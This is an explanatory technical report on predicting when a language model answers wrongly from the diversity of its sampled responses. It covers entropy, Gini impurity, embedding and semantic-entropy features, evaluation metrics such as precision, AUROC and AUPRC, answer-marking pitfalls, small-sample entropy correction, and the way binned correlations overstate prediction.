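# Predicting when a language model will answer a question wrongly from features of its sampled responses

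## The prediction task and how it is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader often cannot tell them apart from a single response. One way to catch wrong answers is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the responses differ. Researchers train a classifier on these measurements, using questions whose correct answers they already have, and then use it to flag new answers that are probably wrong. In *Diversity Measures*, Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023) trained such classifiers for three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers.

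### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a temperature below one makes the likeliest tokens likelier still, a temperature above one gives the unlikely ones a better chance, and at zero the software simply takes the top token every time. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

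$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the third token rarely appears. At temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one unusual draw can change the final answer. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may make hundreds of draws, and an early mistake in a calculation can carry through to the end.

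Even at temperature zero, a model doesn't always produce identical text, because the hardware adds noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) documents token probabilities that shift with the type of processor and the number of requests it handles together. The experiments on sampled responses rely on the deliberate randomness introduced by a temperature above zero.

The usual way to get one answer from several responses is a majority vote, which Ngu and colleagues take from a 2022 paper on "self-consistency" by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues. If a model answers an arithmetic question 20 times, and 11 responses give 42, six give 40 and three give 36, the majority answer is 42. The agreement, which is the share of sampled responses that give the majority answer, is 11/20, or 0.55. The full version of the method weights each response by the probability the model gave it. The plain count approximates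 this and needs only the answers.

Some studies mark a separate response instead of the answer the vote would pick. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), for example, measures uncertainty from ten samples at temperature 1.0 but marks a separate response generated at temperature 0.1. When the samples are closely split, that response may not match the majority answer.

### What the classifier may look at

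Ngu and colleagues treat the language model as a black box. Their classifier's inputs are diversity features, numbers that measure how much the sampled responses differ from one another. They compute these features from the responses alone, without token probabilities or access to the model's internal computation, because most commercial models do not provide the probabilities.

That was true in 2023 and is still largely true. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, developed a failure detector that does need token probabilities, so they had to leave out the Claude models, which exposed none. From GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could get the probabilities of only the top 20 tokens at each position. Temperature has also become harder to control. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts a temperature setting or a request for token probabilities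 only with reasoning switched off, and according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. An outsider can still ask either model the same question ten times and count the answers, but cannot repeat the 2023 study's comparison of five temperatures, at least with reasoning on.

### What counts as a failure

A failure is a question that the model answers wrongly. The classifier learns to predict a binary label, failure or success. A person or program assigns the label by marking the model's answer, and different marking rules can give the same answer different labels.

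Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the answer is one letter. Numerical answers are nearly as easy once a program has found the number. Thoria and colleagues told their models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem inside a box and extracted it by pattern matching, which works as long as the model follows the format. If an algebra problem asks for two numbers and the model gets only one right, the researcher must decide whether to count the response as a failure or give it half a point. With partial credit, the researcher must also choose how many points count as a success.

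The scoring rules are least reliable for free-text answers. A popular rule is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order, calculates the fraction of each text that sequence covers, and combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1. *The Illusion of Progress* follows common practice in counting a response as correct if it scores above 0.3, and its error analysis includes two responses that this rule misjudges. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and the year 1813. The reference answer is just "1813", so only one of the twelve words matches, and the correct response is marked wrong with a score of about 0.15. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference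 was "24 episodes". That response counts as correct because half the words match, which gives a score of 0.5.

These errors don't cancel out. Mistral 7B, prompted without worked examples, got 7.8% of questions right by ROUGE-L on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. When a second language model judged the same answers for meaning, it marked 39.0% correct. The base rate, the share of all questions that Mistral 7B gets wrong, was therefore 92% by ROUGE-L and 61% by the second model's judgments.

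Judge models mark answers more accurately than word overlap does, but they also make mistakes and may mark the same answer differently on a second run. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found automated marking in 61 of them. Only 14 of those 61 compared the automated marks with human ones. Ilia and Aziz could not identify the marking rule in seven papers.

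*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer exactly. Short exact answers are also the easiest to count in a majority vote.

### One hundred questions, twenty failures

Suppose a model answers 20 of the 100 questions in a test set wrongly. A classifier flags ten questions, including seven that the model answered wrongly.

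| | Failures | Successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 77 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged questions that are failures, which is 7/10, or 0.70. Recall is the share of all failures that the classifier flags, which is 7/20, or 0.35. Accuracy is the share of all questions on which the classifier either flags a failure or leaves a correct answer unflagged, which is (7 + 77)/100, or 0.84.

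When a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a classifier that never predicts an error has an accuracy of 0.80, even though it misses every wrong answer. Because high accuracy can be misleading in this way, the discussion below relies mainly on precision and recall.

Precision also needs a baseline for comparison. Flagging ten questions at random would catch two failures on average, and flagging 50 would catch ten. Either way, the average precision is 0.20, the same as the base rate. This is the knowledge-free baseline ("knowledgeless" in the 2023 paper), and a useful classifier has to beat it. The classifier's precision here is 3.5 times the baseline.

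The value of the flags depends on how they are used. A system that abstains on the ten flagged questions answers the other 90 and gets 13 wrong, so its error rate drops from 20% to about 14%, but it also withholds three correct answers. If a person checks the ten instead, they find seven errors. The system could also pass the flagged questions to a stronger and more expensive model, which would then handle a tenth of the traffic. A hospital might accept many false alarms to catch a few more errors, while a trivia app probably would not.

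### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a risk score for each question, and the user decides how high the score must be before it triggers a flag. Lowering that threshold catches more failures and lets in more false alarms. The same imaginary classifier might give these results:

| Questions flagged | Failures among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
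| 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The curve starts high if the riskiest-looking questions are failures, and it always ends at the base rate, because that is the precision when every question is flagged. The area under the curve, AUPRC, summarizes it in one number. Adding up the area in steps from these five rows gives about 0.52. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random flagging would score the base rate, here 0.20.

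AUROC is the other common summary, and about 60% of the papers in the survey by Ilia and Aziz use it. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so random scoring gives 0.5 whatever the base rate. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one failure and one success. Interpolating between the rows of the table puts the AUROC near 0.80, so the classifier orders roughly 1,280 of the pairs correctly.

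That fixed floor makes AUROC convenient, but AUROC can make a classifier look better than it is. When the classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 here flags 40 questions, 60% of its flags are wrong. The problem gets worse as failures get rarer, because wrongly flagging even a small fraction of a large number of successes produces many false alarms. Thoria and colleagues chose the area under the precision-recall curve as their main measure for this reason.

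Both summaries inherit the errors of the marking rule. If the marker flips each label at random with probability $p$, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the expected result is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped at random, an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74. Random flips move every method's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of methods stays the same. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can change that ranking. ROUGE-L, for instance, tends to mark long responses wrong, which makes any risk score that rises with length look better than it is. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with labels from the judge model. Ielanskyi and colleagues also chose the marking rule that most favoured each method. With this choice, one simple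 score, the probability of the least likely token in the response, ranked in the top three in four of eight cases, up from one.

Calibration measures how well the classifier's scores work as probabilities, which AUPRC and AUROC do not. If a classifier assigns a failure probability of 0.3 to a large group of questions, about 30% of them should be failures. Halving every probability would ruin the calibration but leave both areas unchanged, because they depend only on the ranking. A good ranking may be enough for someone who only wants to check the ten riskiest answers, but weighing the effort of a check against the harm of an error requires the actual probability. Balanced training, which shows the classifier equal numbers of failures and successes, tends to distort that probability.

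### Why the baseline moves from benchmark to benchmark

The baseline for precision is what random flagging would achieve, which is the base rate, or the share of questions the model answers wrongly. This rate depends on how hard the questions are for the particular model, and it ranged from 5% to 84% in the experiments of Thoria and colleagues. A precision of 0.80 would be sixteen times chance at the lowest rate and slightly worse than chance at the highest. On a precision-recall plot the baseline is a horizontal line, and Ngu and colleagues draw a separate dashed one for each of their three benchmarks. These lines are informative only because the test sets kept their natural mix of failures and successes. If the sets had been artificially balanced, random flagging would have a precision of 0.50 on every benchmark.

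The classifier's own precision moves as well, even if its skill stays the same. In the example it flagged 35% of the failures (7 of 20) and 3.75% of the successes (3 of 80). With those two rates held fixed and a base rate of $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.35\,b}{0.35\,b + 0.0375\,(1-b)}$$

| Base rate | Precision of random flagging | Precision of the classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.6 |
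| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.2 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but it appears to work far better on the hard benchmarks in the third column and far worse on them in the last. AUPRC has the same problem because it is an average of precisions. Raw precision and AUPRC therefore cannot be compared across benchmarks. Dividing by the baseline only partly helps, because the ratio cannot exceed 1.2 on a benchmark with a base rate of 0.84.

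Changing the marking rule has the same effect within a single benchmark. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, random flagging has a precision of 0.92 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.61 with the judge's labels, so a precision of 0.80 would be worse than random with the ROUGE-L labels but well above random with the judge's.

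## How sampled responses are turned into features

Ngu and colleagues compute three diversity features from a model's sampled responses. Entropy and Gini impurity depend on how often each answer occurs, while centroid distance depends on how far apart the responses lie after a second model converts them to vectors. Counting identical answers works well when answers are short and exact. For free text, where one answer can be worded in many ways, other researchers group responses by meaning or measure the similarity of every pair.

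### Entropy and Gini impurity

Ngu and colleagues treat each answer as a set of elements, such as the numbers that solve an algebra problem. If $m$ responses give the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the frequency of an element $e$ is the share of answers that contain it:

$$P(e) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(e \in a_i)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(e \in a_i)$ equals 1 if answer $a_i$ contains $e$ and 0 otherwise. Entropy $H$ and Gini impurity $G$ are then

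$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e) \qquad\qquad G = 1 - \sum_{e} P(e)^2$$

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. This report uses the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in units called nats. Another base would multiply every value by the same constant and leave the ranking of questions unchanged.

If a model answers an arithmetic question ten times and gives 12 seven times, 15 twice and 9 once, the answer frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

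$$H = -0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

$$G = 1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$$

The agreement is 0.7. If all ten responses said 12, entropy and Gini impurity would both be zero. If all ten were different, entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30, and Gini impurity would be 0.90. When each response gives one number, Gini impurity is the chance that two responses picked at random with replacement disagree. Both features ignore how far apart the answers are, so a stray answer of 12,000 counts the same as a stray 13.

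The two features carry nearly the same information because Gini impurity is the leading part of entropy. For any frequency $p$ above zero, $-\ln p$ equals $(1-p) + (1-p)^2/2 + (1-p)^3/3 + \dots$, and substituting this into the entropy formula gives

$$H = \sum_e P(e)\,(1-P(e)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_e P(e)\,(1-P(e))^2 + \dots$$

When the frequencies add up to one, the first sum equals the Gini impurity. The remaining terms give extra weight to rare answers. In the example, the lone 9 supplies 29% of the entropy and 20% of the Gini impurity.

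Because of that difference, the two measures occasionally rank a pair of questions in opposite orders. When ten responses split evenly between two answers, entropy is 0.69 and Gini impurity is 0.50. When seven responses agree and the other three each give a different answer, entropy rises to 0.94 but Gini impurity falls to 0.48. Such reversals are uncommon, and Ngu and colleagues found that removing only one of the two features from their classifier generally made little difference. They also released *LangDiversity*, free software that computes both measures, according to its PyPI page.

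### When an answer contains two numbers

Gini impurity can be negative when an answer contains more than one element. If every response gives a pair of numbers, each response adds to two frequencies, so the frequencies sum to two. If all ten responses give the pair 3 and 5, both numbers have a frequency of 1. Entropy is then zero, as it should be for identical answers, but Gini impurity is $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$.

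Ngu and colleagues do not mention this effect, which follows directly from their formulas. Some further cases show how far it goes:

| Ten responses | Entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| All give 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All give 3 and 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Five give 12, five give 15 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Five give 3 and 5, five give 3 and 7 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Five give 3 and 5, five give 4 and 6 | 1.39 | 0 |
| None contains a number | 0 | 1 |

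Ten responses split evenly between two unrelated pairs have the same Gini impurity as ten identical single numbers. If the average response contains $s$ different numbers, the formula can be rearranged as

$$G = (1 - s) + \sum_e P(e)\,(1-P(e))$$

The sum measures disagreement, while $1 - s$ depends only on how many numbers the model returned. Gini impurity therefore reflects both, and a classifier that also has the entropy can partly separate them. If problems with two unknowns are harder for the model, knowing how many numbers it returned would help the classifier predict failures for a reason unrelated to disagreement. This can't happen on multiple-choice questions, where each response is one letter.

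Splitting answers into elements also discards information about which elements occurred together. If ten of 20 responses give 1 and 3 and the other ten give 2 and 4, each number has a frequency of 0.5. The frequencies are the same if the pairs 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4 occur five times each. Entropy and Gini impurity are therefore the same in both cases, although agreement drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Treating each complete pair as one answer preserves the pairing and makes the frequencies sum to one again, so ten identical pairs have a Gini impurity of zero.

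### Centroid distance and the missing minus sign

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a trained model assigns to a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, so the lists can serve as coordinates. Ngu and colleagues embed each response with a model called Sentence-BERT, find the mean of the vectors, called the centroid, and compute the average distance to it:

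$$\text{centroid distance} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(\text{embed}(a_i),\, c\big)$$

Here $c$ is the centroid and $d$ is a distance function. The feature needs one run of a small embedding model per response. It also works when there is no short answer to extract, or when the researcher also wants to compare the written reasoning.

Centroid distance depends on where the embedding places the answers as well as on how many responses give each one. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places 12 at (0, 0), 15 at (1, 0) and 9 at (0, 1). The seven-two-one split above has its centroid at (0.2, 0.1) and a centroid distance of 0.41. If the embedding instead places 15 at (0.1, 0), close to 12, the distance falls to 0.19 for the same responses.

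Embedding distance can miss disagreement between numerical answers. If five responses give 5 and five give −5, the entropy is 0.69, but the two answers differ by only one character, so their embeddings may be nearly identical. Ngu and colleagues tested both measures on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 math word problems. They gave each test question to GPT-3.5 with 20 different prompts and kept the answer from the prompt whose responses were least diverse. Choosing by entropy cut the failure rate by 45% relative to the average prompt, while choosing by centroid distance raised it by 18%. One explanation they suggest for the increase is that the embeddings lose the minus sign.

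More recent embedding models also handle numbers badly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For example, a model should place a question about who owns over 15% of a company closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%. Average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 0.56, and older encoder models, the family that includes Sentence-BERT, averaged 0.51.

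This supports the minus-sign explanation only indirectly, because Deng and colleagues did not test negative numbers, and the embeddings of two answers can be equally close to that of a question while being some distance apart. Still, a researcher with exact numerical answers has little reason to prefer embeddings, since comparing the numbers takes less compute and is more reliable.

### Grouping free text by meaning

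Exact comparison works poorly for sentences because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two are merged into one answer with probability 0.9.

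Kuhn and colleagues merge responses automatically using an entailment model, a smaller language model trained to classify whether one text implies another. They group two responses together if each implies the other. The model also needs the question as input, because the word "Paris" alone implies nothing about France. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 responses by hand and found the method 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

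The number of semantic sets is the number of groups formed when responses with the same meaning are put together. In an example from *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023), a question asks which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the responses "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" form two sets. This feature ignores how the responses divide among the sets, so ten responses score 3 whether they split 7-2-1 or 4-3-3.

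Semantic entropy takes the division into account. If $C$ is one group of responses with the same meaning, then

$$SE = -\sum_{C} p(C)\log p(C) \qquad\text{with}\qquad p(C) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the language model gives to response $s$. In this original form the feature needs token probabilities. The discrete version replaces $p(C)$ with the share of sampled responses in the group, so it needs only the text. On the arithmetic example it is the same as ordinary entropy, 0.80.

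Leaving out the token probabilities seems to do little harm. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared versions with and without them across five open models and found nearly identical distributions over the groups. Neither version was clearly better at identifying wrong answers. The probabilities did help when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample, because they gave it less weight than a count would.

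The grouping step matters more. Splitting responses that share a meaning raises the entropy, and merging responses that differ in meaning hides a disagreement. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o-mini's responses by meaning for 131 questions that allow several correct answers. On questions where the responses differed in meaning, the entailment model matched the person's grouping for 85% of pairs of responses. Grouping by distance between embeddings matched it for 82% at its best setting.

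Even when responses are grouped perfectly, their diversity does not measure error. One of the 131 questions asks for a piece of music by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred, so ten different responses could all be right. Conversely, a wrong answer that the model gives every time has a semantic entropy of zero. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

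### Comparing every pair of responses

Average lexical similarity avoids the entailment model altogether. It is the mean ROUGE-L score, the measure of word overlap introduced above, over all pairs of responses:

$$\text{lexical similarity} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{ROUGE-L}(s_i, s_j)$$

Unlike entropy, this feature is higher when the responses are less diverse. For the bare answers 12, 15 and 9 from the arithmetic example, 22 of the 45 pairs match, so the average is 0.49. The feature takes little compute but has the same faults as ROUGE-L has when used to mark answers. "It is in Paris" and "It is not in Paris" score 0.89 despite their opposite meanings, because they differ by only one word.

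Lin and colleagues build three further features from pairwise similarity. They give each pair of responses a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. This can be the number of words the two responses share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, or the entailment model's probability that one response implies the other, averaged over both directions. The responses form a network in which a link of strength $w_{ij}$ joins each pair, and the degree of response $i$ is the total strength of its links, $D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$.

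The degree score is the average dissimilarity over the whole network:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

The eigenvalue score is a continuous version of the number of semantic sets. It uses the normalized graph Laplacian, the matrix $L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, where $W$ holds the similarities, $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of $L$, then

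$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

A network made up of clusters with no links between them has one zero eigenvalue for each cluster, so each cluster adds 1 to the score. Weak links between clusters give intermediate values. For two responses with similarity $w$, the score is $2/(1+w)$. It is 2 if the responses are unrelated, 1 if they are equivalent and 1.33 if their similarity is 0.5. An intermediate score suits answers such as "Olympia" and "Greece", which are related but not equivalent.

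Eccentricity resembles centroid distance, but its coordinates come from the network. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues assign each response a position $v_i$, and similar responses end up near one another. The score is

$$U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert v_i - \bar v\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean position.

For short exact answers, where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if answers $i$ and $j$ match and 0 otherwise, the definitions of these scores reduce to simpler ones. The degree score equals the Gini impurity, and the eigenvalue score equals $K$, the number of different answers. Eccentricity equals $\sqrt{K-1}$ if it uses $K$ eigenvectors. The graph scores can therefore add information only when similarity can take values between 0 and 1.

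Lin and colleagues also score individual responses, whereas entropy assigns one value to the whole question. They measure confidence in a response by dividing its degree by $m$. In the arithmetic example, each response of 12 gets a confidence of 0.7, which equals the agreement, and the single response of 9 gets 0.1.

The choice of similarity measure affected the results more than the choice of score. In one example, a model gave ten explanations of why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Most were poor, but few contradicted each other, so a similarity based on the absence of contradiction made the model look certain. When similarity instead required the responses to imply one another, the model correctly looked uncertain.

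### What the features cost

All the features require several responses, and generating those responses usually takes most of the computation. Ten responses take roughly ten times as much as one. The table lists what else each feature requires for ten responses and gives its value for the seven-two-one split where the counts determine it. In the last six rows, similarity is 1 between matching answers and 0 between different ones.

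| Feature | Value | Additional requirement | Additional work for ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.70 | Extracted answers | Counting |
| Entropy | 0.80 | Extracted answers | Counting |
| Gini impurity | 0.46 | Extracted answers | Counting |
| Centroid distance | Depends on embedding | Embedding model | 10 model runs |
| Lexical similarity | 0.49 | None | 45 word comparisons |
| Number of semantic sets | 3 | Entailment model | Up to 90 model runs |
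| Semantic entropy, discrete version | 0.80 | Entailment model | Up to 90 model runs |
| Eigenvalue score | 3 | Entailment model | 90 model runs |
| Degree score | 0.46 | Entailment model | 90 model runs |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | Entailment model | 90 model runs |

Ten responses form 45 pairs, and comparing each pair in both directions takes 90 runs of the entailment model. Twenty responses take 380 runs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Grouping usually needs fewer runs, since a new response only has to be compared with one member of each existing group. The graph scores need the model to be run on every pair, unless they use word overlap, which requires no entailment model.

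Kuhn and colleagues consider these comparisons much less computationally demanding than generation, because the entailment model is much smaller than the language model. The comparisons can still be slow on a conventional processor. In a later experiment with five language models and six sets of questions, McCabe and Huang (2026) estimate in *SENECA* that the language-model work took 30 to 35 hours on graphics processors. Grouping the responses took about three days on a conventional processor.

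### What ten samples can reveal

Agreement among ten responses can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1. Ten responses can split among answers in 42 ways, ignoring which answer is which, so entropy can take at most 42 values. Some splits have the same entropy. For example, a six-two-one-one split and a four-three-three split both have an entropy of 1.09, although their agreements are 0.6 and 0.4. Many questions in a large test set will therefore tie, and a threshold must flag all the questions in a tie or none of them. Twenty responses can split in 627 ways.

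Entropy estimates from small samples are also noisy. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, its true entropy is 0.33. Ten responses will still all agree about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} = 0.35$, giving a measured entropy of zero.

The errors also do not average out. Over many repetitions of this example, the mean measured entropy is 0.27, about a fifth too low, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers and the formula assigns zero probability to any answer missing from the sample. The shortfall is greater when there are many possible answers. With 50 equally likely answers, the true entropy is 3.91, but the entropy measured from ten responses cannot exceed 2.30.

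McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall in real models by comparing estimates from ten responses with a reference value from 100. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error of discrete semantic entropy ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the five models. Their correction, which estimates how many meanings the sample has missed, reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The error fell less where responses varied little. For one model on a set of general-knowledge questions, it went from 0.09 to 0.06.

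Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from a small sample. A standard solution is to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of everything not in the sample, as the share of observations that occurred only once. In the arithmetic example, only the 9 occurred once, so the estimate is 1/10. This rule fails at the extremes. If all ten responses differ, the estimate is 1, which leaves no probability for the answers that did occur. If every answer occurs at least twice, the estimate is 0, so the rule makes no correction.

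SENECA, the method of McCabe and Huang, estimates the missing mass $M$ by requiring it to be consistent with itself. It takes a trial value of $M$, reduces the observed frequencies $p_a$ by the factor $1-M$, and spreads the probability $M$ evenly over an estimated number $v$ of unseen answers. From these adjusted probabilities it calculates how much probability a sample of $m$ responses should miss on average. The right value of $M$ is the one that reproduces itself:

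$$M = (1-M)\sum_a p_a\big(1-(1-M)p_a\big)^m + M\left(1-\frac{M}{v}\right)^m$$

With the reduced frequencies $q_a = (1-M)p_a$, the corrected entropy is

$$H_{\text{corrected}} = -\sum_a \frac{q_a \ln q_a}{1-(1-q_a)^m}$$

The denominator is the chance that answer $a$ occurs at least once in the sample. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare answers in the sample, to make up for similarly rare answers that did not occur. If $v$ is 1 for the arithmetic example, the missing mass is 0.095 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

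McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on simulated draws from 72 known distributions. With ten draws and more than ten equally likely answers, the root mean square error fell from 1.39 with the ordinary formula to 0.49 with SENECA. With ten or fewer possible answers, it fell from 0.33 to 0.25. They repeated the simulations with 20 draws and twice as many possible answers, and SENECA again had much smaller errors than the ordinary formula when there were more answers than draws.

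The improvement in flagging wrong answers was much smaller. In the experiment with five language models, SENECA had a higher average AUROC than discrete semantic entropy, but so did four older corrections. The average AUROCs of these five methods differed by at most about 0.00055. A variant of SENECA that uses the eigenvalue score to estimate the number of possible answers ranked third. The eigenvalue score itself, which doesn't estimate entropy, ranked above it.

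One reason is that AUROC measures only how the questions are ordered, and a correction that raises most entropy estimates by similar amounts makes them more accurate without changing that order much. Also, when all ten responses agree, SENECA returns zero, as the uncorrected formula does, so a unanimous wrong answer gets the same score as a unanimous right one.

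## Correlation studies: does failure rise as answers spread?

On average, models fail more often on questions where their answers scatter, which is necessary for a flag based on scatter to work. In 2023, Ngu and colleagues found this pattern on three benchmarks, with correlations that look almost perfect. But those correlations describe averages over large groups of questions, and studies that treat each question separately find a much weaker relationship.

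### The 2023 correlations

Ngu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on three complete question sets: CSQA (multiple-choice knowledge questions), DRAW-1K (math word problems), and a last-letter task (joining the final letters of several words). They repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

They then sorted the questions into cumulative bins. For a given entropy, a "cumulative minimum" bin contains every question with at least that entropy, and a "cumulative maximum" bin contains every question with at most that entropy. Each bin had to contain at least 100 questions. Ngu and colleagues plotted the failure rate of each bin against entropy, fitted a straight line and reported R-squared, the share of the variation among the plotted points that the line accounts for. These are the values at temperature 0.7:

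| Benchmark | Questions | R-squared, cumulative minimum | R-squared, cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 9,741 | 0.808 | 0.799 |
| DRAW-1K | 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| Last letters | 3,000 | 0.876 | 0.979 |

Gini impurity gave similar trends, but centroid distance was less consistent. As centroid distance increased, the failure rate rose steadily while it was below 0.5, but above that level the trend sometimes reversed. In the cumulative minimum plots, it reversed on the last-letter task at the two lowest temperatures and on CSQA at all five. In those cases, the model failed less often on questions with the most scattered responses than on those with moderately scattered responses.

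Ngu and colleagues suggest that when a model is usually wrong, scattered answers may hit the right one by chance. They note that the reversal is weaker on DRAW-1K, where a guess at a number is unlikely to be correct. This explanation fits CSQA, which offers a short list of options, but it's less convincing for the last-letter task, because a random string of letters is also unlikely to be correct. Some of the reversal could be noise. The bins at the end of a plot may contain only 100 questions, and with that many, a failure rate near 0.5 has a standard error of five percentage points.

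### Why binned averages fit so well

A high R-squared over cumulative bins says little about how well entropy predicts the outcome of one question. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 at each of five entropy levels, and fails on 300 of them:

| Entropy level | Failures out of 200 | Failure rate at this level | Failure rate at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
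| 1 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.27 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.28 | 0.343 |
| 4 | 72 | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 78 | 0.39 | 0.390 |

A straight line fitted to the five cumulative rates in the last column has an R-squared of 0.99, but one fitted to the 1,000 individual outcomes (1 for failure, 0 for success) has an R-squared of 0.02. Flagging every question at the highest level catches 78 failures and raises 122 false alarms, for a precision of 0.39 against a base rate of 0.30. The AUROC is 0.59.

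Most of the gap comes from averaging. The model answers each question either rightly or wrongly, and most of that variation is unrelated to entropy. Taking the failure rate of each bin averages out this variation, leaving only five rates for the line to fit. R-squared also measures how straight the trend is, not how steep it is. If the five failure rates were 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, R-squared would be 1, hardly different from before, but the AUROC would be 0.79.

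Researchers knew long before language models that averaging data within groups can strengthen a correlation. Abel and Waugh (1966), in *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations*, compared the income and food consumption of 80 low-income families. R-squared was 0.24 for the individual families and 0.75 after they averaged the families within seven income groups. The slope was the same in both analyses, with each extra dollar of monthly income associated with about 10.5 cents more food a week. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to show how much the correlation depends on the size of the groups. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine regions.

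Economists still use binned plots widely, but these plots hide the spread of the individual data. In *On Binscatter*, Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019) show this with four data sets that have very different amounts of scatter but identical binned plots. The problem is slightly milder for failures, because each outcome is either 0 or 1, so the failure rate in a bin determines the scatter within it. Readers still need to know how many questions are in each bin to work out how well entropy separates failures from successes.

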